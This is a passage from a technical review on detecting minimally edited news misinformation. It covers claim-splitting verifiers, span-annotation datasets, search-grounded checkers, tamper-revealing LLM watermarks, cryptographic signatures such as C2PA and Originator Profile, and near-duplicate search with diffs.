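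For the bridge, the core would be that the town opened it, with "1951" and "after two winters of flooding" attached. TriQua could mark only the year, which is very close to marking a false span, but its scoring system would still count the other two parts as supported. Partial credit makes sense for measuring a text's overall accuracy, but it makes a single altered detail count for even less.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

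One argument for splitting a claim into parts and checking each separately is that true details can hide a false one. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), when a model judges a whole claim at once, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh the evidence against a third. Whether splitting fixes this depends on how the system combines the separate verdicts. The paper describes its rule inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that any refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, two true parts would still outvote the false one.

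Tests have not shown a consistent benefit from splitting claims into smaller parts before checking them. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the central fact.

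TriQua did better overall than two other methods of splitting claims, but not better than checking the whole claim. With the largest model tested, its F1 was 85.9%, compared with 86.2% for whole claims. With a smaller model, the scores were 83.5% and 87.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to strictness, because rejecting one part could cause a true claim to be rejected. They gave the models the evidence, so the test did not measure whether smaller claims make evidence easier to find.

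In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied how evidence is matched to the parts of a claim. They used 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles from within two days of each event, and split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Human annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and picked out the sentences that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each complete rumour was true or false.

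| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with all the evidence, and human labels | 0.587 |
| Parts with their own evidence, and human labels | 0.627 |
| Parts with all the evidence, without labels | 0.581 |
| Parts with their own evidence, without labels | 0.549 |
| Parts with their own evidence, and Qwen's labels | 0.596 |
| Parts with all the evidence, and Qwen's labels | 0.434 |

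Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a rumour into parts helps when each part has its own evidence and reliable labels. But the clearest gain came from giving the model human verdicts on the parts, which a working system would not have. Without labels, the parts scored slightly above the whole rumour when the model had all the evidence, and slightly below it when each part had only its own evidence. An automatic system would also lack evidence sentences picked by people. When the model had all the evidence instead, it scored 0.581 without labels but only 0.434 with Qwen's labels, so unreliable verdicts seem to have done more harm than splitting. The two results with Qwen's labels apparently come from a smaller set of rumours, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

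Qwen was also poor at recognising false parts. It found 31% of them, and only 28% of the parts it called false were false. The test set had only about 21 false parts, but a checker would have to recognise such parts in a mostly true article.

Most of these experiments used short claims that a model could also judge without splitting them. A news article has too many claims to judge at once, so a system has to divide it. Checking one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context, may lose less information than breaking every sentence into single facts. The system could split a sentence further if the evidence contradicted part of it.

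### Marking false spans with the real story available

In *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), people marked the false words in 280 fake news stories, each paired with a real one. The stories contain 1,749 sentences and come from a collection published in 2018. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 240 of the fakes from real articles, keeping the topic, length and style similar. The other 40 were celebrity stories that had circulated online.

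Two annotators compared the fake and real stories, marked the shortest pieces of text that showed a difference, and labelled how each piece differed. "Inconsistency" means the fake distorts a detail in the real story, and "no mention" means the real story has nothing corresponding to the marked text. A third label covers other problems, such as spelling mistakes.

One real story reported that nearly 40% of responding US institutions saw a drop in international applications, according to a survey of 250 schools. The fake version said almost 70% of US colleges and universities saw an increase of at least 1% over two years. Annotators marked six parts of the fake sentence. The percentage of institutions, their description and the word "increase" were inconsistent with the real story. The size of the increase and the two-year period did not appear in it. The sixth was a misspelling of "received".

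If someone has changed a year, a checker can find the correct one in the real article. An added sentence about cracks in the bridge has to be checked elsewhere, because the real article doesn't mention them. The added sentence could even be true, but *MisSpans* counts any detail that doesn't match the real article as misinformation, so strictly speaking it tests whether a story departs from its source.

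Fifteen language models received both stories and had to find the false spans, label them and explain what was wrong. For the second and third tasks, the researchers supplied the correct answers to the earlier tasks. The table shows how six of the models did when the instructions contained no worked example. The "exact" score counts only the words that both the model and the annotators marked, while the "overlap" score counts any shared part of a span.

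| Model | Finding spans, exact F1 | Finding spans, overlap F1 | Labelling spans, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 0.302 | 0.429 | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.291 | 0.426 | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.287 | 0.420 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.267 | 0.371 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.211 | 0.285 | 59.8% |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.703 | 0.846 | 95.7% |

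A worked example raised DeepSeek's exact score only to 0.304, the best result in the study. Models missed false spans more often than they marked true text as false, especially when a sentence contained several false details. They also missed subtle changes, such as calling the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory a "controversy" when the real story said "hoax". Explaining a span was easier when the model had its location and error type.

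The fakes in *MisSpans* are often complete rewrites, so the low scores are better evidence about heavily rewritten articles than about small edits. These models might still notice a changed year if they had the original beside it. A word-by-word comparison easily finds a one-word edit, but in a complete rewrite it would mark true sentences too. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The exact score also depends on how annotators divide a sentence. One fake story claimed that a Brazilian goalkeeper convicted of murder had "multitudes of supporters" who were happy to see him "vindicated". One annotator marked a long passage as "no mention", while the other marked the two quoted phrases as inconsistencies. Liu and colleagues considered both readings defensible but preferred the shorter spans. They settled such disagreements before calculating the agreement shown in the table.

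### What a tweet changed in an article

*MANITWEET* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task with social media posts. A system receives a tweet and the news article it refers to, and has to decide whether the tweet misrepresents the article and identify both the new detail in the tweet and the original detail in the article. If a tweet names John Smith as a film's director and the article names Jane Doe, the system should return both names. If the tweet only adds something, the system should leave the original detail blank.

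The dataset contains 3,636 tweets and 2,688 articles. ChatGPT wrote the 3,116 tweets for training and development, mostly by replacing or adding the name of a person, place or event, and people wrote the 520 in the test set. The best system used ChatGPT to pick out sentences that only expressed opinions, and combined it with a smaller model trained on the task.

| System | Detecting manipulation, F1 | Finding the new detail, F1 | Finding the original detail, F1 |
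|---|---|---|---|
| One graduate student | 89.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| Best combined system | 73.5% | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 19.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4 | 70.2% | 22.9% | 10.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo was nearly as good as the combined system at detecting manipulation, but worse at showing what had changed. All three systems were worst at finding the original detail. These results predate 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

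The researchers examined 50 errors that the smaller model made without ChatGPT's help. In about 40%, the model failed to find the original detail, usually leaving the answer blank as if the tweet had added a detail instead of replacing one. Another 25% came from mistaking an opinion for a manipulation. The rest were other false alarms, missed manipulations and failures to find the new detail.

The researchers think the blanks may come from the training data, where a blank was by far the most common correct answer. Article length may be another reason. The model could process at most 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the test articles averaged about 2,610. The original detail may often have been in a part the model never received.

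In a sample of 100 manipulated tweets, 85 changed only names, 10 misattributed quotations or actions, 3 used exaggeration or understatement, and 2 changed times. This is weak evidence about what people usually change, because ChatGPT's tweets focused on names by design and a model trained on them helped choose the human-written tweets for the test. Some of the articles were themselves false, so a tweet could count as manipulated because it corrected the article.

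### Making altered articles for training

Marking false spans by hand is slow, so researchers often have a model create altered articles instead, which also gives them a record of which details changed. *Fact Manipulation in News* (Golob and Sittar, 2024) tried this with reports about the war in Syria. It listed seven facts for each report, including the victims, the attacker, the cause of death and the place. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then changed three of the seven in each of 100 articles, one fact at a time.

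A check by the model indicated that more than 90% of the new facts were in the edited articles, but the old ones often remained too. If the model moved an attack to another town, it might still name a neighbourhood in the original town. In longer articles, it sometimes changed a name only near the beginning. Some edits didn't make the article false, as when the model described victims as civilians and the original had already implied that they were.

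A detector trained on such articles could learn to look for contradictions and miss a careful edit that leaves none. The Nikkei researchers partly avoided this problem by replacing every occurrence of a word. Golob and Sittar instead asked the model about one fact at a time, such as whether the deaths in the article had occurred in a certain place. They found by hand that the model was better at checking facts this way than at rewriting, so they used the checks to catch failed edits. They examined only ten of the final articles closely. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

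### Searching for today's news

A checker that relies on a fixed collection of documents can't catch a false detail about an event that happened this morning. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Manicod, a system built for such cases. It searches Google for a claim, downloads three relevant pages and selects five short passages from them. Llama 3.1 8B then uses the passages to classify the claim as true or manipulated and generates an explanation.

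The test used 2,500 headlines, many with short summaries, from 20 days in July and August 2024. The researchers made 4,270 false versions, of which 2,243 reversed the meaning and 2,027 changed a name, number, date or similar detail. The edits changed an average of 8.4 characters in texts that averaged 126.7. One edit raised the death toll of a plane crash in Nepal from 18 to 180. For changed details, Manicod received credit only if its explanation mentioned both the false detail and the original one.

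| System | Genuine headlines recognised | Reversed meanings caught | Changed details caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without search | 43.4% | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 57.9% | 56.5% | 66.6% |
| Manicod | 65.7% | 93.9% | 91.0% |

Searching helped with all three kinds of headline. Manicod caught more than nine in ten changed details, which is very good for such small edits. The headlines came from Google News, the BBC, The New York Times and Fox News, so the search probably often returned the original or another report of the same event. Finding a source that close may be harder for a local story.

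False alarms are a bigger problem. Manicod flagged 34% of genuine headlines according to the accuracy in the table, or 41% according to the counts in the paper's appendix. If one headline in a hundred were altered, only about one flag in 40 would be correct. At either false-alarm rate, nearly every genuine article with 30 claims would have at least one flagged by mistake.

Manicod's overall F1 of 0.856 makes it look better than it is because most headlines in the test were false. A program that flagged every headline would have scored 0.77.

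Some false alarms came from errors in the small model's reasoning. It rejected a headline that called Keir Starmer the British prime minister because it relied on outdated information that Rishi Sunak held the office, although the search results correctly named Starmer. It also rejected a report that President Biden had ended his re-election campaign, giving as its reason that he had quit the race, which means the same thing. A stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes.

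A better model can't supply missing evidence, though. Manicod's instructions were to call a claim true if it found no evidence against it, so an altered detail that no other source mentioned would be labeled true. Treating every unsupported claim as false would flag exclusive reports and many ordinary details, such as the source of the bridge's stone.

Human annotators checked the parts of Akhter and colleagues' rumours against news articles from within two days of each event, and did not have enough evidence to settle 34% of them. The researchers suggest that future systems mark such claims as "unresolved" until more evidence appears. That would stop a system from guessing, but readers may have already seen and shared the article before that evidence appears.

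Later evidence can also contradict a headline that was accurate when it appeared. A death toll may rise from 12 to 19 during the day. Before Biden withdrew, he was still saying he would run. Meng and colleagues tried to imitate a search on the day of publication, but some web pages had changed since then. A checker therefore has to compare the dates of the claim and the evidence as well as their contents, or it may mistake an old number for an altered one.

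## Showing that a published text has been altered

When there is no outside evidence to check a text's claims against, a fact-checker can still test whether the text matches the version its author released. The fact-checker can do this without knowing whether the claims are true, but something from the original must survive, such as an archived copy or a pattern hidden in its wording.

### A watermark that breaks where words change

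A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that software can later test for. Developers usually want it to survive editing so that people can't easily remove it, but a watermark that survives editing is poor at revealing changes. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a watermarked text full of praise that a detector scored at 0.95. After edits turned the praise into harsh criticism, the score was still 0.85. Anyone who relied on the watermark would wrongly blame the model for the criticism.

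*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that breaks where the text is edited. In the simplest version, a secret key divides the model's tokens (words or pieces of words) into two groups, A and B. The program pushes the model to alternate between the groups by raising the odds that each token comes from the group whose turn it is. In the misinformation test described below, it multiplied those odds by about 90.

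Suppose a model with this watermark had written the bridge passage, and each word was one token. The words "in 1931, after" might follow the pattern A, B, A. If "1951" belongs to group A, changing the year to 1951 produces A, A, A. The detector scores each token by the share of alternating pairs among the two that contain it and a neighbour. "1951" scores 0, the words on either side score one half, and the other words score 1. A low score marks the likely place of an edit.

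If 1951 belongs to group B, the pattern stays intact and the detector misses the change. With groups of equal size, about half of one-token replacements would go undetected. Inserting one token always breaks the alternation, because the new token matches one of its neighbours. Deleting one token also breaks it, but deleting two in a row does not. Xie and colleagues also tried a longer pattern with four groups, which caught many of the two-token deletions. However, it needed a stronger push to work well and lowered the quality of the text more.

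### Small false edits to watermarked text

For the misinformation test, the small language model OPT-2.7B wrote 139 texts of 100 tokens with the two-group pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash then changed at most six words in each text to introduce clear misinformation. People checked 50 of the altered texts and found that 90% contained it.

| Tokens changed | Texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
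| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3 to 9 | 36 | 91.7% |

With so few texts, the differences between the rows could be due to chance. The result for one-token edits is also higher than expected if most were replacements, so many may have been insertions or deletions, such as an added "not".

Xie and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% in all their experiments, though they don't repeat the figure for this one. The rate applies to positions in a text rather than whole texts, and in their main experiments it meant that 10% of positions away from any edit had a flag within three tokens. By chance, a real edit would have a flag that close only about 10% of the time, so luck cannot explain the detection rates in the table.

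But a 10% false-alarm rate is high for judging a whole article. Each false alarm affects about seven to nine positions, so an unaltered text would have slightly more than one false alarm per 100 tokens. If they occur at random, about 70% of unaltered 100-token texts would have at least one, and an unaltered 800-word article would typically have more than ten. The method can suggest which words to check, but a flag is weak evidence that anyone has changed the text.

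A strong watermark could also make the model itself write false statements. Suppose the model gives the correct year a probability of 95%, and the other 5% belongs to wrong years in the group the watermark favors at that point. Multiplying the odds of those wrong years by 90 raises the chance of a wrong year from 5% to 83%. If the model writes the correct year anyway, the pattern breaks and the detector may flag a true date. Xie and colleagues found that a stronger push lowered the quality of the text, but they did not measure its effect on factual accuracy.

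Later designs also try to show where a text was altered. *Anchor-ECC* (2026) checks a text block by block, using the kind of code that lets storage devices detect corrupted data. When a block fails the check, the program identifies a few places where the text may have been edited.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, put two watermarks in the same text, one that survives edits and one that breaks easily. Their method labels a text "Intact" if it finds both, "Tampered" if it finds only the durable one, and "No-Watermark" if it finds neither. Without the durable watermark, a heavily edited text could look as if it had never been watermarked. In their tests, the method detected more tampering than the others they compared.

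### Ordinary articles have no watermark to break

All of these methods protect only text written by a watermarking model. They cannot reveal a changed year in an article by a human reporter, because the original contains no watermark.

A publisher could add a watermark to a finished article, but only by changing its wording. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having language models rewrite existing texts with a watermark. This worked well for books, but most approaches did poorly on text that has to be exact, such as computer code. A newspaper using this method would have to let a model reword its reporting, and it could not accept any changes to quotations.

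Companies have begun to use watermarks widely, but mainly to show that a model was involved. According to *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026), Google watermarks Gemini's text, and Anthropic has started watermarking Claude's. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company introduced its watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026.

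Claude's watermark influences only choices between words that would serve equally well, so it does not push the model towards a wrong year. But it is sparse in factual passages, which offer fewer such choices. It would also probably survive light editing, so if someone changed one number in an article that Claude had written, the watermark would still indicate Claude's involvement and would not reveal the change.

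The watermark is no more useful if Claude makes the edit, because nearly all the words in a minimal-edit revision come from the human original and the watermark has very little to attach to. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that people may have changed a marked text after Claude processed it. The company offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including media and fact-checkers.

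### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program can calculate from any text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 letters and digits whether the text is a sentence or a book. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

Changing 1931 to 1951 in the bridge passage alters only one digit, but the new hash would look unrelated to the old one. A hash therefore detects the smallest edit as easily as a complete rewrite, whereas detectors of AI-edited style need many changed words. But the hash also changes with an extra space or a different kind of quotation mark, so a publisher has to standardise such details first. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, though a publisher could narrow it down by calculating a separate hash for each sentence.

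A hash is useful only if the reader can get the correct one. Otherwise, a deceiver could publish the altered passage with a new hash that matches it. A digital signature addresses this. The newspaper signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The deceiver can delete the signature or sign with a different key, but can't forge the newspaper's signature without its private key.

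The secure connection that browsers mark with a padlock offers much weaker protection. *Subresource Integrity* (2025), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), explains that such a connection authenticates the server but not the content, so an attacker with access to the server can still change what it sends. The standard lets a page specify the hash of a file it loads, so the browser can reject any other version.

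A reader cannot tell from a broken signature alone whether the change was a lie or a correction. If the newspaper had printed 1951 by mistake and later changed it to 1931, the corrected passage would not match the original signature. The newspaper could sign the new version, but the old signature would remain valid for the old text. Someone could still circulate the mistake with a genuine signature, and a reader would need to know that a newer version existed.

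A missing signature is even weaker evidence that a copy has been altered. Most articles never had a signature, and signed articles can lose theirs when people copy only the text. Suppose 1,000 copies of a signed article are in circulation. Ten are altered and have no signature, and 90% of the unaltered copies have also lost theirs. An unsigned copy would then have a 1.1% chance of being altered, compared with 1% for any copy.

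### Signed news in 2025 and 2026

The best-known system for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI. The system attaches a signed record, called Content Credentials, that can describe who published a file and how they edited it. In February 2026, C2PA announced version 2.3 of its standard and reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications.

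Few public uses of Content Credentials seem to involve news text. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry's technical standards body IPTC, notes that the system now supports text. But the public uses it lists mainly involve images, video, cameras and AI-generated content. For example, France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and IPTC signs the images attached to its own blog posts. The list includes no publisher that signs the text of its articles.

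Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to attach the record to text. A publisher can put it in the code of a web page, place it in a comment block, or add it to the end of the text as invisible characters. These characters can survive copying and pasting, but not if someone copies only a paragraph from the middle.

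In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Unicode contributors Constable and Hadley (2026) conclude that this last method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to written characters. The C2PA scheme stores data in characters intended for selecting between different forms of a visible character. Software that removes characters used in unexpected ways might therefore delete the signature from a copy whose wording hasn't changed.

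IPTC acknowledges the system's other limits. Any change to the signed content invalidates the signature, and the software cannot tell whether the change was malicious. People can remove the record, and most readers never see it because browsers don't display it by default. IPTC also maintains a list of verified news publishers, but *Media Provenance* states that IPTC vouches only for a publisher's identity. If a newspaper signs an article that gives the wrong year, the signature will still be valid.

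Japanese newspapers have gone further with signed text. Originator Profile, a system developed in Tokyo, signs articles and links each signature to third-party-verified information about the publisher. W3C's *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025) records a demonstration in which a browser extension checked an article on the Yomiuri Shimbun's website. The signature covered the headline and body text, so changing a digit in either should make the check fail. The developers also showed a page combining signed articles from several sources, which could help readers detect changes made by a news aggregator.

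By August 2026, the Yomiuri and the Asahi Shimbun, Japan's two largest newspapers, had built the system into their publishing software, according to PPC Land's *Yomiuri and Asahi gain cryptographic IDs* (2026). Dozens of other newspapers had joined the project, but only a handful of members had fully adopted it. The organisers aim to have 50 major organisations using it by early 2027. The Chrome version of their extension for developers then had 67 users, and they had not yet released an extension for the public.

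The signature is part of the web page, so someone who sees only a link on social media cannot check it there. It also offers little protection against a copy on another site. The German broadcaster DW describes a fake version of the French newspaper Le Parisien at an address ending in ".top" instead of ".fr". A site like that could publish a real article with one false number and no signature. Readers would have to know that the newspaper normally signs its articles and notice the missing signature.

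### Finding the original

A checker doesn't need a signature if the original is still available. The simplest way to find it is to search for the exact words of a distinctive sentence from the suspicious article. If that sentence contains the false detail, the search may fail, but another sentence will usually work because the deceiver has left most of the article unchanged. For the altered bridge passage, the sentence about the quarry would be a good choice.

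Search systems can do the same thing on a large scale with near-duplicate search, which divides each text into short overlapping phrases and compares them. Exact hashes don't help, because the original and the altered version have unrelated hashes. The 60-word bridge passage has 56 five-word phrases. Changing the year alters five of them, so the two versions share 51 of the 61 distinct phrases they contain, or 84%. In an 800-word article, changing one word would leave an overlap of about 99%.

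Comparing every phrase in millions of articles would take too long, so a method called MinHash makes a short summary of each one. It assigns a random number to every phrase and keeps the lowest number in each text. For the two bridge passages, the lowest number is equally likely to belong to any of the 61 phrases. The chance that it belongs to a shared phrase, in which case both texts keep the same number, is therefore 84%. With 100 different sets of random numbers, the summaries would match in about 84 places.

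To avoid comparing every pair of summaries, the program can divide each into 20 blocks of five numbers and examine only pairs of articles with at least one identical block. If the texts share a proportion s of their phrases, the chance of finding the pair is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

This is over 99.99% for the bridge passages, but less than 1% for two articles that share 20% of their phrases.

Once the checker has both texts, a word-level diff program can compare them. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then marks everything else. For the bridge passage, the series has 59 words, leaving only "1931" in one version and "1951" in the other. The program filters out the true material that makes the edit hard to notice in a single article. Comparison with the originals also exposed Ruwiki's changes.

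Newspapers shorten agency reports, write new headlines and update figures, so a diff may show dozens of honest changes around one false one. The diff also doesn't show which version is correct. If someone archived the publisher's own page before the change, that copy shows the publisher's text as of that date. Several saved copies could also show whether the publisher later corrected the article.

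Archives have large gaps. An undated article in the Columbia Journalism Review reports that independent web archives favour front pages over full articles. It adds that the US Library of Congress archived digital publications only selectively, so most digital news was not archived. If a publisher deletes an article that nobody has saved, there may be nothing left to compare.

A paywall can also prevent a checker from comparing an altered copy with the original, even when the original is still online. A search engine may find the headline and opening paragraph, but a checker without a subscription cannot read the rest and would miss a small edit further down.

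Phrase matching and diffs don't work when the altered text is a translation, because its wording will differ from the original throughout, even if the checker translates it back. Names, dates and figures usually survive translation, so the checker can search for an unusual combination of them and then compare the details one by one.

A full paraphrase in the same language causes much the same problem, as Metales and colleagues found with reworded copies. But someone who paraphrases an article to hide its source is no longer making a minimal edit. The paraphrase loses the reporter's wording, and if a model writes it, detectors of AI-edited style have much more to find.
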